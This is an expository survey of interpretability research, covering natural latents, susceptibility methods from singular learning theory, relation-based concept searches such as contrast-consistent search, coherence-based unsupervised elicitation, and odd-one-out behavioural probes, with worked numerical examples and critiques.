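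Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

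Almost no summary of a real system meets the conditions exactly, so a pass-or-fail definition would reject nearly all of them. The errors measure how far a candidate summary is from meeting each condition. Suppose each photograph in a collection shows the two ends of a dumbbell. Each end is equally likely to be black or pink and has one of 32 scratch patterns, chosen at random. The two ends are the same colour in 99 out of 100 dumbbells.

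| Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, which contains no information | 0.92 | 0 |
| The colour of the left end | 0 | 0.08 |
| The colour and scratches of the left end | 0 | 5.08 |

The constant leaves out something the ends share, while the third candidate includes details they don't share. A researcher would know from those numbers which way to adjust her candidate.

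Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, but the mathematics doesn't determine the division. The choice affects the bound on the error, which is poor if we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables and much better if we treat them as two batches of 500. Some observables have no natural latent. The theorem also applies to models with explicit latents, but a trained network is a table of weights, and someone still has to find the latents in it.

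### The pragmascope and its first experiment

In *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth says he would like a "pragmascope" (from the Greek *pragma*, thing), an instrument that would take in a trained network, and perhaps its training environment, and output a data structure representing the network's concepts. He compares it to a thermometer, which is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will warm the other. The equivalent regularity for a pragmascope would be the convergence that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

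This means the instrument can be tested in several ways. Networks trained on the same data should produce overlapping readings. Two networks with the same reading should predict the same things accurately on new data, and a network should do badly on questions about any concept missing from its reading. Wentworth didn't know what form the instrument's output should take, so he first proposed an experiment that didn't depend on the answer, which was to try to translate everything one network had learned into the terms of another.

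The experiment starts with two networks of different architectures, trained on the same data until both fit it perfectly. Their weights can't be compared one by one, because a weight in one network has no counterpart in the other. But a change to the training images affects both networks, so Wentworth used the data to compare them.

The loss L measures a network's total error. Large networks have more weights than they need to fit their data, so the loss stays flat in many directions around the trained weights θ and rises steeply in others. The steep directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and they correspond to whatever the data constrain most tightly. At the trained weights the gradient of the loss is zero. If the images change by a small amount dx, further training would move the weights by some dθ until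 the gradient is zero again. For networks trained to zero loss, this gives

(Σₙ Jₙᵀ Lₙ″ Jₙ) dθ = −Σₙ Jₙᵀ Lₙ″ (∂fₙ/∂xₙ) dxₙ

where fₙ is the output on image n, Jₙ = ∂fₙ/∂θ, and Lₙ″ is the second derivative of the loss on image n with respect to the output. The sum in brackets on the left is the Hessian.

A network with a single weight, f = θx, shows how the formula works. Fitting it to one data point, x = 3 and y = 6, with loss ½(θx − y)² gives θ = 2. The Hessian is x² = 9, and the factor multiplying dx is xθ = 6. If x moves to 3.03, then dθ = −6 × 0.03 / 9 = −0.02, so the new weight is 1.98. Refitting from scratch gives 6 / 3.03, which is also 1.98 to two decimal places.

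In the full experiment, the researcher picks a steep direction in the first network and solves for the change in the images that would push the weights along it. She then uses the second network's equation to calculate how the same change would move its weights. Wentworth predicted that these weights would move approximately along the second network's own steep directions. The experiment would give one angle for each direction tested.

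Wentworth tried it on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated all the effects, and he concluded that the phenomenon he had predicted wasn't very relevant. The formula may explain this. With the usual loss for a choice between two classes, Lₙ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one of them. That is 0.25 for a borderline image and about 0.001 for one the network classifies with 99.9 per cent confidence, so one ambiguous digit can count for as much as 250 clear ones. Wentworth had meant to measure what the network had learned about digits but mostly measured where it was unsure, as his own First Law would predict. He could tell because the result showed which images dominated, which a bare "no match" would have hidden.

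A commenter had expected those images to have a lot of influence and suggested reweighting the data. Wentworth thought something like that might work but had moved on to another design. The commenter also warned that if every image has a white background, a network can use an arbitrary combination of white pixels as a constant, and a second network need not use the same combination. The calculated change to the images might then alter those pixels in a way that is meaningless for the second network.

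Another commenter objected that even a match would prove little, because two networks with zero loss must behave very similarly, and similar behaviour might be enough to produce similar Hessians. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar Hessians, though. For example, f = abx gives identical outputs with a = 2 and b = 1 as with a = 20 and b = 0.1, but when both versions are fitted to the same data point, the second has 80 times the curvature. Still, the objection correctly identifies a missing comparison, since a match would be persuasive only if networks that behave alike but work differently failed to match. The commenter proposed using networks with some remaining error, so that their behaviour would differ.

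### Directions in which a generated image can change

For his second design, Wentworth switched to image generators, which turn a list of numbers z into a picture. A generator's Jacobian, J = ∂(image)/∂z, records how quickly each pixel changes as each input number changes. The singular value decomposition, J = USVᵀ, splits those changes into independent parts, each pairing an input direction vᵢ with an image direction uᵢ. A small step in z along vᵢ changes the picture along uᵢ, and the singular value sᵢ is the size of the change per unit step. A large sᵢ indicates a degree of freedom in the picture, such as the slant of a digit. If sᵢ is close to zero, small changes to the input barely move the picture along uᵢ.

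Wentworth took two trained generators and found inputs that made them produce approximately the same picture. Roughly the same directions in image space were degrees of freedom in both. He also calculated the Jacobian for separate patches of a picture. A local version of the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that patches far apart should depend strongly on the same few input directions, and should be nearly independent once we hold those directions fixed. These two properties roughly correspond to redundancy and mediation, and he found the prediction "basically correct". He gave no figures and described both experiments as "rough heuristic testing", without predictions carefully derived from the theory.

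The results are encouraging but have simpler explanations. If a generator has only a few inputs, all its patches depend on those inputs by construction, whether or not it has learned any abstractions. The independence of the patches is more informative, but interpreting it would require a comparison with an untrained generator.

The worry about input-output behaviour is also stronger here than for the Hessian, because the Jacobian depends only on that behaviour. Any two generators that have learned what a handwritten seven looks like will let it lean or thicken, whatever their internals. The commenter who had suggested reweighting argued that such methods are too local. Networks with very different internals can behave identically on realistic data, and a method that examines only small changes around that data can't tell them apart. Wentworth himself had said that the experiment revealed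 little about the networks' internals. It tested whether the pictures contain natural abstractions, not how a network represents them.

### An uninformative failure

Wentworth and David Lorell next tried to turn the theory into a product. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes how they spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users edit them, hoping that each edit would change something a person would recognise as one thing. They planned to try "the easiest and hackiest thing at every turn", which they thought probably wouldn't work, but they expected to learn from trying.

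The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake". Its failure provided little useful feedback because too many things could have caused it. The theory might be wrong, or it might be right and the shortcuts too crude to find the latents. The latents might also have been the right ones but hard to edit without spoiling the rest of the picture.

Failure was also likely whether the theory was right or wrong. Suppose the two had been 70 per cent sure of the theory, and had given the crude version a 10 per cent chance of working if the theory was right and none if it was wrong. A failure would then lower their confidence to 68 per cent, and the project's expected information yield would be 0.04 bits.

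In the comments, Wentworth adds that the editor worked about as well as his earlier experiment with the small MNIST generator, but the standard was higher. In the earlier test, the method only had to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", while the editor had to do things like moving one person's head. Similar performance therefore counted as a success in one project and a failure in the other, so readers can infer very little about what the method can do from the verdict alone.

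### Starting from the world or from the network

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) returns to the two prongs of Wentworth's strategy, now called "territory-first" and "mind-first". The territory-first approach looks for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suit them regardless of the observer. An ideal gas's temperature, for example, would be as useful a summary to an alien or a superintelligence as it is to a person. Natural latents came out of this approach. They indicate which information matters at a distance, but not how best to represent it or what laws connect the resulting variables.

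The mind-first approach starts by training networks on data from the physical world, preferably images or video. Researchers would then examine what the networks represent and in what format, and repeat this with other architectures and datasets to see what converges. Ideally they would discover how training imprints patterns on a network before knowing what the patterns are, and could then use networks to learn about the world. Wentworth considers this the less developed of the two approaches.

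Wentworth's preference for images is contentious. *The Plan − 2024 Update* argues that words are already high-level representations, so studying a network trained on text teaches us about relations between the words "human" and "dog" and only indirectly about humans and dogs. Commenters replied that text corresponds more closely to the concepts people use, and that a grid of pixels is a far messier record of the world than a sentence. Wentworth sees that messiness as a reason to use images, because he wants to know how a network gets from pixels to the concept of a dog.

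Other critics doubt that the theory covers enough. One commenter on the 2025 update argues that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the particular architecture of the human mind. If so, studying the world outside the mind would not reveal them. Another compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. Temperature is the easiest kind of case for the theory. No experiment has answered either criticism.

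### Susceptibilities

The 2025 update names singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates learning to the shape of the loss around a solution, as a probable foundation for the mind-first approach. A group around the mathematician Daniel Murfet has run the most extensive experiments that use it. As in Wentworth's Hessian experiment, they calculate how a network would respond to a change in the data, but they change how often each example occurs instead of altering the examples.

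Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, consider a small shift in a language model's training text, for instance towards legal documents. If q is the original distribution and q′ the legal one, the shifted distribution is (1 − h)q + hq′. The susceptibility of a component C, such as one attention head (a part of the network that moves information between positions in a text), is

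χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ_C⟩/∂h = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL), evaluated at h = 0

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only C's weights change, and ΔL is the loss on legal text minus the loss on ordinary text. The average ⟨·⟩ and the covariance are over networks close to the trained one. Their weights w have probability density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where w\* is the trained network's weights, nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss, and γ sets how strongly it favours weights close to w\*.

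The second form of the equation makes the experiment practical because it requires no retraining. A researcher varies the weights around their trained values, records both quantities at each step, and calculates how the two vary together. Physicists similarly use a material's fluctuations in the absence of a field to infer how it will respond to one. The researcher can also replace the legal documents with a single token (a word or word fragment) in its context. After she subtracts the average, a negative value suggests that the component helps predict that token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

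Baker and colleagues did this for the 16 attention heads of a small two-layer model, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They arranged the results in tables with a row for each token and a column for each head, then looked for the main patterns of variation. One pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues repeated phrases, so if "Prior Art" has appeared once, it predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. The same separation appeared in all four networks they trained independently.

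This is good evidence that the method can find real structure, since earlier experiments had identified the circuit by other means. It is weaker evidence that the method would have led anyone to discover the circuit, because an analyst who didn't already know about it would have had to decide that such a small share of the variance was worth interpreting. We should also question the researchers' choice of attention heads as the units, given Wentworth's warning about picking an ontology in advance.

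In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find concepts in the data instead of choosing them beforehand. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The algorithm found 510 clusters of tokens to which the model's heads responded similarly. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, and the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the members.

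Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model in the same family. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading much into that rate, partly because their algorithm puts each token in only one cluster, while several features can be active at once. The clusters also remained coherent when they recalculated the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, although clustering the larger models afresh produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably don't have fewer concepts, so the method probably missed some. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a study of how these response patterns develop during training, found their overall structure "remarkably similar" across training runs.

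### Whether the responses reveal a network's internals

The objection that local methods can't distinguish networks with the same behaviour applies to susceptibilities too. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on 38,019 simple machines whose workings they knew exactly. Each machine reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. All gave the same answers on a set of test strings, but some sent accepted and rejected strings through separate internal states, while others used the same states for both.

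The susceptibilities separated the two kinds of machine. Snikkers and colleagues also proved that separate paths force certain blocks of the susceptibility matrix to have rank two or less, so each row in such a block is a combination of at most two patterns. They constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the Hessian misses. The objection therefore fails as a general claim. Machines that behave alike but work differently make different errors when their machinery is changed slightly, so these changes can distinguish them even though small changes to the inputs can't. The demonstration used machines with a handful of states, and it doesn't show that the method can reveal the internals of a large network.

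Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, come closest to joining the territory-first and mind-first approaches, because the quantity they vary has a physical meaning. They trained a network on 16-by-16 grids in which each site is filled with probability h, keeping only grids where a connected path of filled sites runs from bottom to top. A site is critical if, given the sites the network has already seen, the path can't exist unless that site is filled. The susceptibility for critical sites was largest when h was small, which suggested that sparser grids make it easier to learn about paths. When they retrained the network with more sparse grids, it did learn to generate complete paths faster, and with more dense grids it learned more slowly.

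That is a real test, because the retrained networks could have shown the opposite. But the researchers supplied the concept of a critical site, so they found out when a network learns a concept of theirs, not which concepts it would form on its own. *Patterning* (2026) reverses this reasoning, using susceptibilities to choose training data intended to produce a desired internal structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this method to removing biases from reward models, which score other models' answers.

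Most susceptibility results have no such check. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled weights, whereas what matters in practice is how a network responds when training continues. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update similarly criticized singular learning theory because its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, while real training moves in small steps and can reach only solutions it can build piece by piece.

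The sampling may also go wrong in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the same kind of sampler in Pythia-1B, a billion-weight model. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained network. When the samples were kept close enough to preserve the predictions, the results reflected little except that restriction.

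Ji and colleagues therefore measured the shape of the loss with a different method that stayed within the safe region. They estimated how tightly the loss constrains each of the model's 144 components, and compared this with how much the predictions changed when they removed that component. The two rankings of the components had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of nested brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

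## Searching for a concept by the relations it must satisfy

In the experiment on grids and connected paths, the researchers had to define a critical site exactly before they could ask when a network learned about one. Often a researcher can't say which inputs a concept applies to, but knows how it relates to other concepts. For example, she may not know what value a network assigns to each possible outcome, so she can't label examples to train a probe. But she knows that the value it assigns to a lottery ticket should be the average of the values it assigns to the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. In a 2023 LessWrong post for a team in Wentworth's track of the MATS research training programme, Kaarel Hänni proposed using such relations to find concepts inside networks without human labels.

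The researcher writes each relation as an equation that should equal zero, such as r(c(x₁), c(x₂)) = 0 for a concept c and two related inputs. She then looks for a feature f that comes closest to satisfying all of the equations when it takes the place of c:

L(f) = Σ r(f(x₁), f(x₂))², summed over all the relations and groups of inputs

Hänni is betting that if the concept is natural enough and the relations are well chosen, the feature with the lowest loss is the network's version of the concept. Since nobody has a complete list of a network's features, the search usually covers every direction in activation space. He calls these directions "prefeatures" because most of them probably aren't features.

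### Defining terms by their roles

Hänni compares the design to Ramsification, a philosophical method for defining a theory's terms by the roles they play in it. His example is a small theory with two unfamiliar terms: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." One can define both terms without understanding either beforehand, by replacing "electron" with X and "charge" with Y and then choosing whatever meanings of X and Y make the sentences true as often as possible.

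He sees two difficulties. It isn't clear which meanings there are to choose from, and some contrived meanings will probably make the sentences true without being anything we would want to call an electron. He suggests that a trained network might solve both problems, because its features provide a definite list of candidates, and many of them should be reasonable abstractions if they help the network do its job. This is a good argument for searching a list of learned features, but a weaker one for searching every direction in activation space, because those directions include many of the contrived meanings.

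### Contrast-consistent search

Hänni's main example is a search for truth that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already carried out. They wanted to find out whether a language model's activations indicate that a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. They took yes-or-no questions and made two statements from each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). A linear probe then assigned each statement a probability p of being true. They called their method contrast-consistent search, or CCS, and trained the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

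[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term enforces consistency by penalizing the probe when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the other term rewards confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities toward zero. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are zero, it is 1.

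A probe that only detects whether a statement ends in "Yes" would still be perfectly consistent and confident. To avoid this unwanted solution, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the "No" statements.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", scored 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct labels scored 83.7. A direction found using only Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on the other tasks, which suggests that it wasn't specific to reviews. Burns and colleagues also put a list of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS still scored 83.8. However, correctly answered questions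 had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than copying the mistakes.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so they used the correct answers for this one bit of information. They suggest that conjunctions could supply that bit instead, which makes sense because "A and B" can't be true more often than A.

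Consistency may not explain much of the success either. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1 per cent accuracy when they ignored it and took the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. Most of the success seems to come from constructing pairs of statements that differ in little except their truth.

### Other features that fit the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains the letter k. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the consistency term is [h − h]² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. They also proved that for any probe, even an imperfect one, replacing p with 1 − p on any set of questions leaves a symmetrical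 version of the loss unchanged.

Since n questions give n pairs of statements, there are 4ⁿ ways to label the statements true or false. Only 2ⁿ of these are perfectly consistent and confident, because exactly one statement in each pair must be true. The two relations therefore provide n bits of information, but none about which statement in each pair is true.

The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can represent every such rule, or that training would find it. But if activations have 4,000 dimensions and there are only 1,000 questions, a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers. When there are many more questions than dimensions, it can't, and the way the network arranges its activations limits the possible solutions.

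Farquhar and colleagues also tested CCS in practice. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated the two words perfectly. Detecting "Banana" alone can't satisfy the loss, because the word appears in both halves of a pair. The probes must have found a combination of the added word and the answer that was high for "positive" with one word and for "negative" with the other. A linear probe could read this combination from the activations even if the rest of the network never uses it.

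A more realistic version of the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice. The search found a feature that tracked agreement with Alice instead of the reviews' sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the feature might not represent Alice's opinion, since it could detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. In another experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then answered as Alice would on new texts about companies, although they classified other topics well.

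### How many relations a search needs

These failures suggest that the search has too few constraints. Suppose a network has a million features, exactly one of which represents truth, and 10 per cent of the wrong features satisfy any given relation. If the relations are independent, about one wrong feature will satisfy six of them by luck, so a careful researcher would want eight. If consistency and confidence were two such relations, about 10,000 wrong features would satisfy both.

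Real relations are rarely independent, because a feature that satisfies one often must satisfy another. If a feature handles "not" and "and" correctly, it must also handle "or" correctly, since "A or B" means the same as "not (not-A and not-B)". Adding a relation for "or" would therefore provide no more bits of information.

Farquhar and colleagues identify a more serious problem. A language model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any reasonably coherent set of beliefs satisfies the rules of logic. Suppose 100 of the million features represent other people's beliefs and pass every logical test, while the rest pass each test independently 10 per cent of the time.

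| Relations tested | Wrong features left if all are independent | Wrong features left if 100 represent other beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 1 | 101 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 100 |

Adding more logical relations will not remove the last hundred features. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns had suggested that such features would be few enough to list and inspect. They doubt this because language models can represent so many features. But even a list of 101 candidates would be a large improvement on a million, provided there was some other way to choose among them.

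Extra relations can also rule out the right feature. The probabilities people assign don't always add up to one, and a network's may not either. If the network's truth feature has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53 per cent chance of passing them all.

Hänni treats a human label as one more relation. If we know that "2 + 2 = 4" is true, we can require the feature to be high for that sentence. In his framework, a concept is more natural to a network if fewer relations identify it, because the researcher then supplies fewer bits. A label on a yes-or-no question eliminates about half of the candidates if their answers are evenly split, so labels could also separate truth from other people's beliefs. But the labels would have to include questions that those people get wrong, and a researcher who shares a mistake can't provide the label that would expose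 it.

### Conserved quantities and utilities

Hänni suggests several searches with different relations. One uses a network trained to predict how a physical system changes over time. Physicists know that some quantities, such as energy and momentum, stay constant as an isolated system evolves. The search would look for features that do the same but vary from one system to another. We could write the loss as

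E[(f(s_t+1) − f(s_t))²] / Var(f)

where s_t is the state of the system at time t. Dividing by the variance excludes features that never change. To find several conserved quantities, Hänni would also require the features to be uncorrelated with one another.

Suppose the network predicts collisions between two perfectly elastic balls on a frictionless track. Their total energy E and momentum P are conserved, but so is 3E + 2P. Requiring the features to be uncorrelated doesn't single out E and P. If E and P are uncorrelated and scaled to have equal variance, then E + P and E − P are also uncorrelated, as are infinitely many other pairs. Hänni recognises that the search might return such mixtures, and asks whether they would at least span the same space as the familiar quantities. E² would also meet the conservation requirement, as would the masses of the balls if they differed from one system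 to the next.

The experiment would still be informative, because physicists know in advance which quantities an ideal network should conserve and can check the whole set of features against them. An extra conserved quantity would reveal something about the network or the system. A missing one would suggest that the network predicts collisions without representing that quantity in a simple form.

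The search for utilities has a worse problem. If a lottery L gives outcome A with probability q and outcome B otherwise, its utility should be

U(L) = q U(A) + (1 − q) U(B)

Hänni points out that the expectation of any random variable satisfies the same equation. Suppose the prizes are holidays in Bergen and Seville. The expected rainfall on a ticket that offers an equal chance of each is the average of the two cities' expected rainfall. The same is true of the expected price of the holiday and the expected length of the flight. However many lotteries the researcher tests, the equation cannot help her distinguish the network's preferences from any other quantity it can average.

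Hänni's remedy is to use prompts or further training to make preferences stand out in the network's activations. That might help the search find utility first, but expected rainfall would still satisfy the equation just as well. The equation leaves out the fact that an agent acts on its utilities. In the most optimistic version of his proposal, Hänni imagines searching for beliefs and goals together and requiring that they combine to produce the agent's choices. Expected rainfall would fail that test unless the agent happened to base its choices on it. The test would require a theory of how the particular network makes decisions, which Hänni describes as available only in the "hyperoptimistic limit".

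### Coherence without a probe

Hänni's team had run none of these new experiments when he published the post, which he described as an interim report. He later co-authored *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which responds to the finding that truth may not be the most prominent difference left in the activations. The method sorts contrast pairs into clusters and subtracts averages within each cluster, which should reduce the effect of a distraction like "Banana".

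Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach, which they call internal coherence maximization (ICM). Instead of searching for a direction in the activations, they search for a set of labels. They show a language model many claims with "true" or "false" attached and ask how well it can predict each label from all the others. The score is

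U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

where yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The algorithm typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. Its logical relations are very simple. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct.

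Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels, and compared them with models trained on labels from people and with CCS probes.

| Task | CCS accuracy (%) | ICM accuracy (%) | Accuracy with supplied labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

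The comparison with CCS isn't quite fair, since a CCS probe only reads a model's activations while ICM retrains the model. ICM also did better than human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was the man's. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the annotators.

Most of this success doesn't come from logic. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical relations, accuracy on common misconceptions fell only moderately. On the task of comparing replies, however, the algorithm almost always gave every claim the same label. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that helps explain both results. They study a close relative of ICM in which the model predicts the labels one after another, so the total −Σ log₂ P is a description length, like those Voita and Titov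 measured for parts of speech. For 1,000 claims, random labels would take about 1,000 bits to describe. Labels to which the model assigns an average probability of 0.9 would take about 152 bits, but an unbroken series of "true" labels, each predicted with 99 per cent confidence, would take only 14.5. The logical relations rule out that solution, and the model's existing concepts account for the rest of the success.

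Coherence search therefore looks for the division of the data that the network can describe most briefly, which makes it a promising way to study a natural ontology. It is less clear why that division should be the true one, because if the training text repeats a mistake coherently, the mistaken labels may have a shorter description than the correct ones. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee about accuracy when some correct labels are available, but it depends on how well the model's expectations match the process that generates correct answers. They offer only a conjecture about when the search works without labels.

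Wen and colleagues built a case where their method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than chance. This is some evidence that the model's idea of a good poem has little to do with the sun. The accuracy score doesn't show what that idea is, though the labels the method chose instead might.

### Criticism of coherence search

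Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that methods that need less compute come close to ICM on several of the same tasks. On the maths problems and the comparison of replies, training a model on its own initial answers, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as training on correct labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM's published results with the published code. On the comparison of replies, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46.

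One of the logical relations contained information from the answer key. In the dataset of common misconceptions, each question comes with several answers, and the algorithm counted the labels for two answers as consistent only if they matched when the correct labels matched and differed when the correct labels differed. With five answers there are 32 possible sets of labels, and this rule leaves two, the correct set and its opposite. The relation therefore supplied four of the five bits needed to label the answers. If the model could identify a single answer as obviously false, it could get the rest right without any information about them.

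Wen and colleagues offered mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' criticism, but Alice's opinions are also predictable from one another. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on data in which another feature was more prominent than truth. In place of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute. It feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples, and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier tests. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of the solution lowered it by less than 2.

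Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were accurate. Combining many directions sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people will most want these methods for questions they can't check. But the failures are useful evidence about a network's ontology. They suggest that Llama 3.1, the model tested, separates left from right more prominently than accurate from inaccurate, and they can be used to rank agreement, punctuation and tense by how strongly each competes with truth.

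Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political claims about what society ought to do, which have no agreed answer. A good truth feature should give those claims intermediate scores. None of the unsupervised methods gave much more confident scores to the maths than to the political claims, even when it ranked the maths solutions well. They acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, and some methods simply separated the two kinds of text.

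## Behavioural probes: judgments, generated examples and generalization

The poem experiment left open what the model's idea of a good poem was. A researcher could find out more by having the model compare thousands of poems, by searching for the poems it rates highest, or by training it to prefer a few poems and looking for other changes in its behaviour. These are behavioural probes, which test the network as a whole. Most need no access to activations, so they work on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. They can also reveal answers that nobody had thought to test for.

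### Odd-one-out judgments

In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The instructions don't define similarity, and the third object changes which kind of similarity matters. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes the human dataset behind much of this work, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Showing each object alongside many others therefore reveals many of its properties.

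A fitting procedure turns the choices into an embedding, which gives each object a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a dimension. Ideally it corresponds to a property, such as being made of metal, and the number measures how strongly the object has that property. If xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the lists for three objects, the probability that k is the odd one out is

P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

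where xᵢ·xⱼ means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. Suppose there are two dimensions, sport and metal. A dumbbell has the values (2, 1), a skipping rope (2, 0) and a saucepan (0, 1). The products are 4 for the dumbbell and the rope, 1 for the dumbbell and the saucepan, and 0 for the rope and the saucepan. The saucepan is then the odd one out with probability 0.94.

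The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ x

while keeping every value at zero or above. The λ term charges for each property an object has. These restrictions matter because the choices alone don't determine the dimensions. If we rotate all the lists together, every product stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. A dimension could then be any mixture of sport and metal, just as a search for conserved quantities could return mixtures of energy and momentum. The restrictions favour solutions in which each object has only a few properties. That is a reasonable assumption about concepts, but it comes from the researcher and not from the network.

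In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. ChatGPT, which accepted only text at the time, received the names of everyday objects with short descriptions, while Gemini received photographs. The 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three. Each model judged about 4.7 million of these sets, matching the sets that 12,340 people had already judged online.

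| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the embedding predicted (%) | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Most that any embedding could predict (%) | 65.1 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories (%) | 83.4 | 78.3 | 87.1 |
| Dimensions with an easy one-label description, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions per object needed for 95–99% of the predictive performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

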